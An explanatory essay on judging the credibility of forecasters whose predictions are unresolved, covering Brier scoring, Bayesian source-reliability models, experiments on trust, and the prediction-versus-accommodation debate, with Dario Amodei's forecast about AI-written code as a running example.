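# How to judge a forecaster whose predictions have not yet come due

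## What is an unresolved prediction, and how are forecasters normally judged?

A forecaster is anyone who makes claims about what will happen, such as a meteorologist giving tomorrow's chance of rain or a company chief saying when machines will do most office work. People usually decide how far to trust a forecaster by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. Resolving a prediction means settling whether it was true or false by a stated criterion, and a forecaster with many resolved predictions has a track record that anyone can score. An unresolved prediction is one whose outcome nobody yet knows, and it cannot yet be scored. Governments, investors and voters may have to act on it anyway, so they need another way to judge the forecaster's credibility, meaning how accurate they expect that person's claims in that domain to be.

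Some predictions cannot be resolved as worded. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on writing forecasting questions, recommends specifying in advance the period a question covers, when it will resolve and how the outcome will be decided. A pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression this year" can claim he was right whatever happens. He has much less room to do so if he predicts a death in a clash between countries in the South China Sea before the end of the year. Even carefully worded questions sometimes go wrong. A question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could turn into a forecast of how fast countries rolled out tests. On Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform whose questions are written fairly carefully, moderators have annulled about 8% of them, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and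 colleagues, 2026).

### Five kinds of unresolved prediction

Predictions in interviews, essays and posts are looser than that. They fall into five kinds. The first three examples below come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that also grades old forecasts.

- Dated but not yet due: in 2025 Guive Assadi put the chance of US unemployment above 10% for any six-month span in the next five years at under 30%.
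- A probability distribution over dates: Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by the end of 2028, with other probabilities for other years.
- Conditional on something that may not happen: METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, said that if the trend of the past six years holds to the end of the decade, AI systems will carry out month-long projects on their own.
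- Undated: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that AI systems will "eventually" do everything humans can.
- Past its date but disputed: in the same answer Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and people still disagree about whether it did.

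On 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. Unlike most forecasts of its sort, this one had a number and a deadline, but it went unresolved because he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

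If he meant all code everywhere, he was wrong by a wide margin. The Information interpreted the prediction that way after the six months were up and asked Anthropic's own chatbot about it. The chatbot gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is a poor measurement, but the estimate would have to be very far off for the true figure to be 90%.

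Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, judged Amodei's prediction probably false even on the most charitable reading, that he meant only Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code, and around 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those used once and discarded, would bring the share closer to 90%. These figures are an informed outsider's guess, based on public remarks and private conversations with staff. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when asked again, that it held "on many teams".

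Early in 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that what he had forecast "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion" anyway. In March 2025 he had spoken only of "the code", not of lines. *2025 in AI predictions* also treats lines as the wrong thing to count, but marks the forecast "False in the relevant sense".

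The best figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. It explains that public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders also covered scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls its merged-code figure conservative because its tracking misses some of what Claude wrote. Even so, the prediction very probably missed its deadline if only merged code counts, though it may have come true roughly on time by the broadest count. More data would not settle which count Amodei had in mind.

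### Judging by outcomes

When a prediction carries a probability and does resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events 90%, 70% and 60%, and the first two happen but the third does not. The scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.15. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Tournaments often double these numbers, as the statistician David Aldous (2021) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, so it pays to check the scale before comparing published scores.)

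The squaring has a purpose. If the true probability of an event is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The first term is due to chance and is the same for everyone. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and an overconfident one who says 90% can expect 0.25. Only that 0.04 gap is due to skill. Whenever the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score (0.01 against 0.09), so a single question ranks the two wrongly 70% of the time. A single miss also proves little, because a forecaster whose 70% is exactly right will still see the event fail to happen three times in ten.

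Another common check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is easy to overrate because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about any particular question. Bosse and colleagues scored several AI models on 1,499 questions about the news, policy and markets, of which about 29% resolved yes. A person who answered 29% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would have been about 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, but worse than the 0.149 and 0.134 scored by two AI models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A Brier score is therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters on the same questions.

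Forecasters sometimes say it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and simulations give this some support. Aldous simulated a contest of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and gave each contestant a typical error, so that someone with an error of 10 points says 60% or 80% when the true probability is 70%. A contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. If the questions are independent, the margin of skill over luck grows as the square root of their number. On that basis, the contestant with a 10-point error would need roughly 140 questions to have a 95% chance of beating the one with a 20-point error, and roughly 450 to have the same chance against the one with a 15-point error.

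*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by a member of Metaculus's staff, is less encouraging. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with rivals whose answers contained random noise. Over 50 questions, a rival who was off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, even a fairly large gap in skill passed the usual test of statistical significance in less than half of the runs. So 100 questions is a reasonable number for detecting a large difference between two people, but too few for detecting a small one. Both simulations also treat the questions as independent, which real ones often are not, and ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

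Picking a winner out of a crowd is harder still. When Aldous ran his contest with 300 people whose errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers and got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many weaker ones happened to err in the direction that events took and so scored better. The effect shrinks when nobody in the field is close to perfect, and Aldous concedes that his assumption of independent errors is unrealistic. In practice, skill matters too. He quotes earlier research on superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who kept their edge for two years running instead of slipping back towards the average as expected. But they had answered hundreds of questions. Someone forecasting the arrival of a technology decades away will never build up a record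 of that size on events of that kind, which is one reason researchers have tried intersubjective scores, which use other people's forecasts in place of the outcome.

### What may change trust before the outcome

Judging by outcomes is one case of a more general way of learning from evidence, Bayes' rule, and the general version still works when there is no outcome. It is simplest in odds. Let one hypothesis be that a forecaster is informed, so that what the forecaster says depends on facts that bear on the event. Let the rival hypothesis be that the forecaster is uninformed and would have said much the same whatever those facts were. Then, after some observation,

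$$\text{new odds of informed} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{informed})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{uninformed})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the old odds that the forecaster is informed are even, and the observation is twice as probable with an informed forecaster as with an uninformed one, the new odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. If the fraction equals 1, the odds stay the same. For example, correctly predicting that a sound bridge will still be standing tomorrow earns a forecaster no trust, since an ignorant person would have predicted the same thing.

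The same arithmetic shows how much Amodei's miss should count against him, if it was one. Redwood Research took his words to imply about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for not reaching it. Suppose a sceptic had given 75% to not reaching it. The ratio in the sceptic's favour is 0.75 / 0.35, or about 2.1, so a listener who began with no preference between the two should now be about 68% confident that the sceptic is the better guide. That is close to Redwood Research's own estimate that its author would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, where a bit is a factor of two. This is some evidence in the sceptic's favour, but one more forecast of the same kind could cancel it.

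An observation should therefore change trust in a forecaster only if it is more likely, or less likely, with an informed forecaster than with an uninformed one. This rule applies to confidence, eloquence, the passing of time, agreement with other experts and a change of mind. For each of these, somebody has to estimate the two probabilities, usually by judgement.

The rule always needs a rival for comparison. The theoretical paper *On comparison of expert* (2017) gives a practical reason for this. A person who tests only one expert and rejects that expert must still rely on an alternative, perhaps another expert or their own intuition, which they may never have tested. In the paper, the tester therefore watches several forecasters over a single run of events and decides which of them is better informed.

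Three hypothetical forecasters make predictions about the same event and agree on what would count as its happening. Ann gives it a 50% chance within 4 years. Ben gives it a 50% chance within 20 years. Cy says only that it will happen.

Ordinary scoring can tell us almost nothing about these forecasts. Ann's will resolve within four years and earn a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Ben's will earn the same score, after a wait of up to twenty years. One forecast each is also too few to judge their calibration. Yet Ann and Ben clearly disagree, because she puts half of her probability on the first four years and he presumably puts far less there, though he has not said how much. Each year without the event therefore affects their standing differently. To measure the difference, we need their survival probabilities, the chance each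 gives that the event will not have happened by a certain time. Cy has given neither a probability nor a date, so no length of waiting could show Cy's claim to be false, although the event's arrival would make it true.

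## Should an unverified claim change trust in the person who makes it?

A listener can check Cy's claim only against what they already believe. People do this all the time. Someone who is confident that vaccines do not cause autism will probably think less of a distant acquaintance at once if the acquaintance says online that vaccines do cause it. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) call this expectation-based updating, which means changing trust in a source based on how well its claims fit what one already believes. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, which means checking a source's claims against known outcomes, as the Brier score does.

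Outcome-based updating works well for something like a pregnancy test, because everyone eventually knows who was pregnant and can count how often the test was right. But it assumes that the outcome is certain. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) note in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that this leads to a regress, since one can always ask why the final observation deserves full trust. This problem is mostly philosophical, though the dispute over Amodei's forecast about code shows that it can become practical. The more common problem is that no outcome is available. In *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) gives the example of a criminal trial, where the court usually has to judge a witness's reliability without any definite evidence.

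### The Bovens–Hartmann model

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of expectation-based updating. An early version of their approach, Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, dealt with test results from faulty instruments, but the same reasoning applies to people. A source makes a claim that is either true or false. The source may be reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which makes the claim with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true. That gives four conditional probabilities of hearing the claim:

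| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Source is reliable | 1 | 0 |
| Source is a randomizer | $a$ | $a$ |

Before hearing anything, the listener gives the source a probability $r$ of being reliable and the claim a probability $h$ of being true, and treats these as independent. A reliable source makes the claim only if it is true, so the chance that the source is reliable and makes the claim is $hr$. The chance that the source is a randomizer and makes the claim is $a(1-r)$. Once the listener has heard the claim, only these two possibilities remain, and the new trust is the share of the total that belongs to the reliable source:

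$$\text{new trust} = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}.$$

The new odds that the source is reliable are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio $h/a$. Here $h$ is the chance, as far as the listener can tell, that a reliable source would make the claim, and $a$ is the chance that a randomizer would. Trust rises only if $h$ is greater than $a$.

Suppose the listener is undecided about the source ($r = 0.5$) and thinks the claim improbable ($h = 0.1$). If the question is yes or no and a randomizer answers by tossing a coin, then $a = 0.5$. The listener's trust falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17.

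Now suppose the question is which of fifty banks will fail first, and the source names one that the listener also gives a 10% chance. Someone guessing at random would name that bank one time in fifty, so $a = 0.02$. The new trust is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83. Although the listener found both claims equally improbable, the first removed most of the listener's trust in its source and the second raised it considerably.

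The report also changes belief in the claim itself, which becomes

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{h\,(r + a(1-r))}{hr + a(1-r)}.$$

This comes to 25% for the coin-tosser and 85% for the fifty banks. Belief in the claim rises in both cases, even though trust in the person making it falls in one. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes the general point that a witness can lose credibility by saying something unlikely and still provide substantial evidence that it is true.

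### Improbable claims and fashionable ones

A claim can be improbable because the listener has some reason to think it false, or merely because it is one of many possibilities. McGrew argues that the second kind of improbability does not lower a witness's credibility. Suppose a witness reports the winning number in a fair lottery with a million tickets. The chance that this number won was one in a million, but a witness making up a number would also have had only a one-in-a-million chance of naming it. Here $h = a$, and trust in the witness does not change. If the listener thought the witness 50% likely to be reliable, they should now be about 50% confident that this number won, up from one in a million.

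The answer changes if the witness says that his own ticket won, because liars are far more likely to make this claim than to name a stranger's number. If one in a hundred liars would make it, $a$ is 0.01 while $h$ is still one in a million, so we should trust him far less.

Being specific therefore keeps a forecaster from losing trust but does not raise trust by itself. In the bank example, trust rose because the listener already thought the named bank was five times as likely to fail first as the average bank. For a listener who considered all fifty banks equally likely to fail first, $h$ would also have been 0.02, and trust would have stayed at 50%.

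Many uninformed people would make a fashionable claim anyway, so its $a$ is high. Since $h$ cannot be more than 1, the likelihood ratio cannot be more than $1/a$. If four in five uninformed commentators would predict a recession, that prediction can raise trust from 50% to at most 56%, even for a listener who is sure the recession is coming. The limit is the same after the recession arrives, because a confirmed outcome sets $h$ to 1. A listener who gives the recession a 60% chance should lower their trust from 50% to 43%, even though they also expect one. By their estimate, an informed source had a 60% chance of predicting a recession, while an uninformed source had an 80% chance.

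Agreement between independent sources can restore some lost trust. In the earlier example, the listener thought a claim had a 10% chance of being true, and their trust in its source fell from 50% to 17% because someone answering by coin toss could easily have made it. If a second, independent source of the same kind makes the same claim, the listener's trust in each source recovers to 33%.

*Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, shows how several witnesses who agree on an odd story can inspire more confidence than if they had agreed on a plausible one. If each witness is 50% likely to be reliable and otherwise guesses at random, a listener who hears one witness should be 75% confident of a claim that is one of two equally likely possibilities, and 51% confident of a claim that is one of fifty. After two independent witnesses agree, the order reverses,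 to 90% and 98%, because two guessers would rarely pick the same answer out of fifty. The calculation fails if the witnesses have talked to each other, so it may not apply to forecasters, who have usually read each other's work.

The weak point of the model is $a$, because the listener has to guess it and the guess can decide whether trust goes up or down. If the named bank had been in the headlines all week, perhaps 30% of uninformed people would have named it, and trust would have fallen to 25% instead of rising to 83%. Merdes and colleagues default to 0.5, following Bovens and Hartmann. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question the listener knows nothing else about, but it lowers trust in anyone who makes a claim the listener thinks is less likely than not.

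The model also treats every claim as a flat assertion. It cannot represent Ann's forecast of a 50% chance within four years, or hedging, which may affect a forecaster's reputation in other ways. And because a reliable source in the model never makes a mistake, a single confirmed error reduces trust to zero, a standard no human forecaster could meet.

### Sources that are reliably wrong

The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model in which the listener spreads their trust over every possible rate of being right, from 0 to 1, instead of sorting sources into two types. A source with a rate of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A source with a rate of 0, which the literature calls anti-reliable, is as informative as one that is always right, provided the listener knows to believe the opposite of what it says. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source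 Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a wary buyer who prefers one car because a used-car dealer praised the other.

Let $b$ be the listener's belief in the claim and $M$ the average of the rates that the listener considers possible, weighted by how probable each one seems. When the source makes the claim, belief becomes

$$b' = \frac{Mb}{Mb + (1-M)(1-b)}.$$

At the same time, the listener multiplies the weight on each possible rate $x$ by $xb + (1-x)(1-b)$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A claim the listener expected shifts weight towards high rates, and an unexpected one towards low rates. If $M$ drops below 0.5, hearing the source make a claim makes the listener less confident that the claim is true.

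A listener who doubts a claim can quickly lose trust in a source that keeps supporting it. Suppose the listener gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and expects the source to be right 67% of the time. That is the average when each possible accuracy rate $x$ is weighted in proportion to $x$, the starting point that Merdes and colleagues use. The source then makes three separate reports in favour of the claim, and the listener updates after each one. Average trust falls to 55%, then 47%, then 41%. Belief in the claim rises to 18% and then 21%, but the third report lowers it to 19%, because by then the listener thinks the source is wrong more often than right. If the claim is true, the listener has mistaken an honest source for a misleading one and will move further from the truth with each new report in its favour.

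### How people respond to unexpected claims

Collins and colleagues tested whether people behave as these models describe. Participants read short texts in which someone made a claim, and they never learned whether it was true. Some claims were expected, such as that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium is. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated how reliable the speaker was before and after reading the claim.

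The researchers ran both versions twice, first with people recruited largely through email lists at Lund University (99 for the belief ratings and 131 for the reliability ratings) and then with 79 people for each version on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The average changes, in points on the ten-point scale, were:

| Rating | Lund sample | Mechanical Turk sample |
|---|---|---|
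| Belief in a claim from a reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim from an unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in a speaker after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a speaker after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Expected claims raised trust in both samples, but unexpected claims clearly lowered it only in the Lund sample. In the repeat, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so there may have been no effect.

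Belief in a claim fell after an unreliable speaker made it, which favours Olsson's model. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a report can never make its own content less probable, because even the worst source is only uninformative. But the drug addict in the cough example has an obvious reason to recommend valium whether or not it helps. That may explain some of the distrust, even if people don't generally believe that such speakers are reliably wrong.

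A further experiment, with 416 people, avoided mentioning reliability. Participants imagined overhearing a speaker make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a neutral claim by the same speaker on a different subject, for instance that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. They rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Most of the gap seems to have come from a penalty for the unexpected claim. Compared with ratings from people who had heard no earlier claim, ratings were 0.56 points lower after an unexpected claim and only 0.09 points higher after an expected one, but neither of these differences met the researchers' standard for a clear effect.

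So people do judge speakers by whether they say expected things, and they carry the judgement over to other subjects. It is harder to tell whether they do this well, because the experiments varied how expected a claim was, which corresponds to $h$, but did not separately vary how likely an uninformed person was to make it. They therefore cannot show whether people would lose trust in a forecaster whose claim was improbable only because it was specific.

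### When the method makes beliefs less accurate

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether expectation-based updating leads people towards the truth. In each run, a listener received ten reports from one source, each saying that a hypothesis was true or false. The simulations varied both the source's chance of being right on each report and how often the hypothesis was true across runs, each from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with 1,000 runs for each of the 441 combinations. One listener updated both belief and trust by Olsson's equations, starting from an average trust of 67%. Another kept trust fixed at 66%. Hahn and colleagues then gave each listener's final belief a Brier score.

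Updating trust brought almost no benefit. When the listeners began with no opinion about the hypothesis, the one that updated its trust and the one that didn't ended with very similar errors. Von Sydow and colleagues report that the updater did slightly worse when the source was right well over half the time. Merdes and colleagues added a listener that applied the Bovens–Hartmann model to one report at a time, and its errors were almost identical to the Olsson listener's.

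None of the three could detect a consistent liar. A listener with no opinion and mild trust believes the first lie a little, so the second lie matches what the listener now thinks and raises trust from 67% to 70%. Each further lie looks like more confirmation. Olsson's model can represent a source that always lies, but a listener who starts out trusting cannot identify such a source from its lies alone. Starting out neutral does not help, because a listener in Olsson's model who expects the source to be right 50% of the time on average learns nothing from any report.

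The results improved when the researchers told the listeners how often the hypothesis was true, to use as their starting belief. If the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false, the Olsson listener's trust came close to the source's real accuracy. The Olsson listener also made smaller errors than the others when the source was wrong more often than right, though its errors were still large in many of those cases. Merdes concludes that the strategy fails systematically under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the listener's background knowledge is accurate enough.

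Even accurate background knowledge could make the listener's beliefs less accurate. This happened when the source was highly reliable and the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false. The informed Olsson listener then had less accurate beliefs than either the listener who never changed trust or an Olsson listener without the background knowledge, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it virtually ignored the reports. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to judge forecasters this way, because the method judged the source most accurately when the listener already knew nearly enough to do without it, and in some of those cases the listener failed to learn from a good source.

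Von Sydow and colleagues let the listeners talk to each other. They simulated groups of 50 for 50 steps, 100 times, at several levels of source accuracy. When the sources of outside evidence were right 66% of the time, listeners who talked and updated their trust were closest to the truth at first, but those who talked and kept their trust fixed later overtook them. In some runs, the groups that updated trust split into camps with opposite beliefs. Each camp treated reports from the other as evidence for its own view, and the split persisted.

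The researchers did not agree on how to interpret this. An early gain in accuracy could be useful when a decision is urgent, such as whether to leave a forest that may have a tiger in it. It seems less useful for forecasts about distant events, where listeners have years to become set in their views. The simulations all used a single true-or-false hypothesis and very simple listeners, so they show how the method can fail but not how often it fails among real people.

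### The circularity objection

The simulations support the complaint that expectation-based updating is circular. I trust the people who agree with me, then count their agreement as evidence that I was right.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has only a 10% chance of being true, but it is in fact true. One forecaster asserts it and another denies it. The listener starts with 50% trust in each and thinks a guesser would be equally likely to say either. By the Bovens–Hartmann formula, trust in the forecaster who is right falls to 17%, while trust in the one who is wrong rises to 64%. The next time the two disagree, the listener will give more weight to the one who was wrong. These changes in trust come entirely from the listener's opinion of the claim, not from any new information about which forecaster knows more.

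Defenders of the method can reply that a single calculation is not circular. The listener starts with a belief and a level of trust, hears a report, and revises both at once by Bayes' rule. The problem arises when the listener uses the revised belief and trust in the next calculation as if they were independent. The report has linked them, because the source is probably reliable if the claim is true and probably unreliable if it is false. A listener who stores the two numbers separately loses that link.

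A listener who updates in this way also gets different results depending on the order of the reports. If every probability in the Bovens–Hartmann model starts at 0.5 and one source says twice that a claim is true and once that it is false, trust in the source ends at 23% when the denial comes last and 33% when it comes first.

Merdes and colleagues describe the remedy, a model that covers all the reports at once. The listener goes back to their original belief and trust and asks how probable the whole set of reports is under each possibility. The order of the reports then makes no difference. This also corrects a problem with Olsson's listener, whose belief rose from 10% to 18% and 21%, then fell to 19%, as three favourable reports came in. When the reports are evaluated together, belief rises to 18%, 25% and 31%.

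This reply is correct as probability theory, and it removes the double counting, but other difficulties remain. Nobody can list in advance everything a forecaster might say, so a real listener would have to remember every past report and redo the whole calculation each time.

The initial level of trust also has a permanent influence. Suppose three listeners with no opinion on a claim hear the same source assert it a hundred times, and use Olsson's model to assess all the reports together. The one who began with an average trust of 67% ends up 99% sure that the claim is true, and the one who began at 33% ends up 99% sure that it is false. The one whose trust was spread evenly around 50% still has no opinion. More reports can't override the starting trust, as evidence ordinarily would, because unanimous reports fit a truthful source and a true claim exactly as well as they fit a consistent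 liar and a false one.

Merdes and colleagues go further and argue that a listener using the combined model does not really learn about the source at all, since the revised trust never affects how the listener treats later reports on the same claim. That seems too strong for forecasters, who make claims on many subjects. Even in a combined model, what a forecaster says about interest rates can properly affect how much the listener believes them about house prices. But the listener still needs an opinion about interest rates to start from, and if that opinion is badly wrong, calculating everything at once will spread the mistake consistently.

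### What outcome feedback adds

A few known outcomes can provide evidence about a source that does not depend on the listener's opinion. Political loyalty is a hard test of whether people use such evidence, because they tend to start out trusting their own side. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly received messages from supporters of their own party or the opposing one, and could learn from outside feedback which sources were reliable. At first they gave more weight to their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other. With experience this bias shrank, and in some cases reversed, as supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources were reliable. They learned the same way whether or not they were paid to be accurate, and whether the topic was political or neutral.

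Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, found the same pattern in two experiments in which Democrats and Republicans revised an estimate each round after hearing from another partisan. Other researchers are less optimistic about learning outside the laboratory. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* starts from the observation that mistaken political beliefs often persist despite repeated fact-checking.

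The difference may be partly due to how clear and frequent the feedback is. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, people learned less well when they were less sure how reliable the sources were, and Lois and colleagues found that how fast people learned depended on how strong the evidence about reliability was. Someone listening to Ann, Ben or Cy gets no round-by-round feedback on the forecast event.

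## What credit does a precise prediction earn before it comes due?

Ann's forecast has a probability and a deadline, and Cy's has neither. Many people would trust Ann more for that alone, years before anyone could know whether she was right. They might have three reasons. Other people can check a precise forecast later. Precision may also be a sign of skill, if people who know a subject draw finer distinctions than people who don't. And forecasters may lose something if a precise forecast fails, which would discourage them from making forecasts they don't believe.

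### Openness to refutation

Vague forecasts can mislead the people who rely on them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan to topple Fidel Castro had about a 30% chance of working. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show what can go wrong when advisers avoid numbers. The phrase also protected the advisers, since it fits success and failure equally well.

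The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must risk being wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he came to see Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis as pseudosciences because their supporters could adjust them to explain anything that happened. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, made specific predictions that observers could show to be false. Popper gave a theory credit for making such a prediction, whether or not it came true.

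Being falsifiable earns a prediction only limited credit before it comes due. Popper did not think a falsifiable theory was probably true, and he denied that evidence could make any theory probable. An astrologer who names the day of the next stock-market crash has made a falsifiable claim, but that is no reason to believe it.

The prospect of a later check does not justify more trust now. Suppose a forecaster says that an event will happen by the end of next year, and a listener thinks it 50% likely that the forecaster is informed. The listener puts the chance of the event at 80% if the forecaster is informed and 40% if not, which makes 60% overall. If the event happens, the listener's trust that the forecaster is informed will rise to 67%. If it doesn't, that trust will fall to 25%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 50%, the same as the listener's starting trust. This holds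 for any choice of numbers, so a listener who expects to be more trusting after the check, on average, should already be more trusting today.

A listener will learn more from a precise forecast once the outcome is known, but has reason to trust it more beforehand only if informed people are more willing than uninformed people to make checkable claims.

### Predicting and explaining afterwards

Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it, which they call accommodation. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues that prediction gives stronger support, using an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results and predicts heads for the 100th. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads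 for the 100th, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

The likelihood ratio explains why. Maher supposes that the person's method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Anyone can read back 99 known results, so doing it is equally probable whether or not the method is reliable, and the odds stay the same. But someone guessing in advance would have only a $(1/2)^{99}$ chance of getting all 99 tosses right, so success multiplies the odds that the method is reliable by $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Even a listener who had put those odds at one in $10^{20}$ should now be almost certain that the method is reliable.

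Maher thinks chemists reasoned like this about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev claimed that the gaps in his periodic table belonged to undiscovered elements, and he described three of them in detail. Other chemists were sceptical, because looking for patterns among the elements had a poor reputation. Then a French chemist found gallium, which matched one of the descriptions, and confidence in the other two rose sharply. After the discovery of scandium, the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third element, germanium. Maher argues that the extra data cannot account for this change, because the number of known elements had only grown from 62 to 64, so the successful predictions must have raised trust in Mendeleev's method.

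Historians disagree about how much it mattered to chemists that Mendeleev's predictions came before the discoveries. According to Maher, though, their precision earned him little credit while they were unresolved. Mendeleev had published detailed, checkable descriptions of elements nobody had seen, and most of his colleagues waited to see whether he was right.

Maher's proof bears on that waiting period because it assumes that a reliable method is at least as likely as a random one to produce a definite prediction on the matter in question. He defends this assumption in Mendeleev's case by saying that boldness showed confidence, and that confidence was evidence of reliability or at least not evidence against it. The assumption is less safe for pundits. Suppose informed pundits are willing to commit themselves on one in ten questions of a certain kind, and uninformed pundits on five in ten.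 A listener who starts out 50% confident that a pundit is informed should drop to 17% on hearing a definite prediction. If the question was yes or no, and an uninformed pundit had an even chance of being right, a correct answer would raise that confidence to only 29%.

Several critics doubt that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason is what makes the hypothesis stronger, so a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues that the order doesn't matter in any scientifically significant way on Maher's account.

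Marc Lange changed the coin example to make a similar point. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, the person who watched them seems about as likely to be right about the next toss as the person who predicted them all. Everyone can see the pattern, so a successful prediction no longer suggests hidden knowledge.

Roger White replied for the other side that theorists aim at the truth as archers aim at a target, some more reliably than others. A theory's fit with the data is evidence of good aim only if the theorist didn't design the theory to fit them. White thinks prediction keeps this advantage even when scientists have all the relevant evidence, because they still can't be sure how reliable their own methods are.

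Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position that is useful for judging forecasters. Overfitting means adjusting a theory so closely to past data that it also fits the random errors in them, which makes it worse at predicting new data. One standard guard against it, the Akaike criterion, scores a model by

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best version of the model}) - k,$$

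where $k$ is the number of quantities the modeller can adjust. A curve with two adjustable quantities and a log probability of −20 scores −22. A wigglier curve with nine, which fits better at −16, scores −25 and so should predict less well. If two researchers propose models that anyone can score like this, it makes no difference which of them saw the data first. The history matters when outsiders cannot inspect the models, because a successful prediction is then some evidence that the researcher did not overfit.

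Other people can examine the trend and assumptions behind Ann's forecast today if she publishes them, but if she publishes only "50% within four years", they have to wait for a result. Keynes's argument leads to the same conclusion, since he thought a prediction's strength came from the reasons for it, which are available before the outcome. The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that predicting can itself count as evidence, because it implies that the predictor has reasons. But in his account this works only for a listener who already finds the predictor credible, so it does not help with a stranger.

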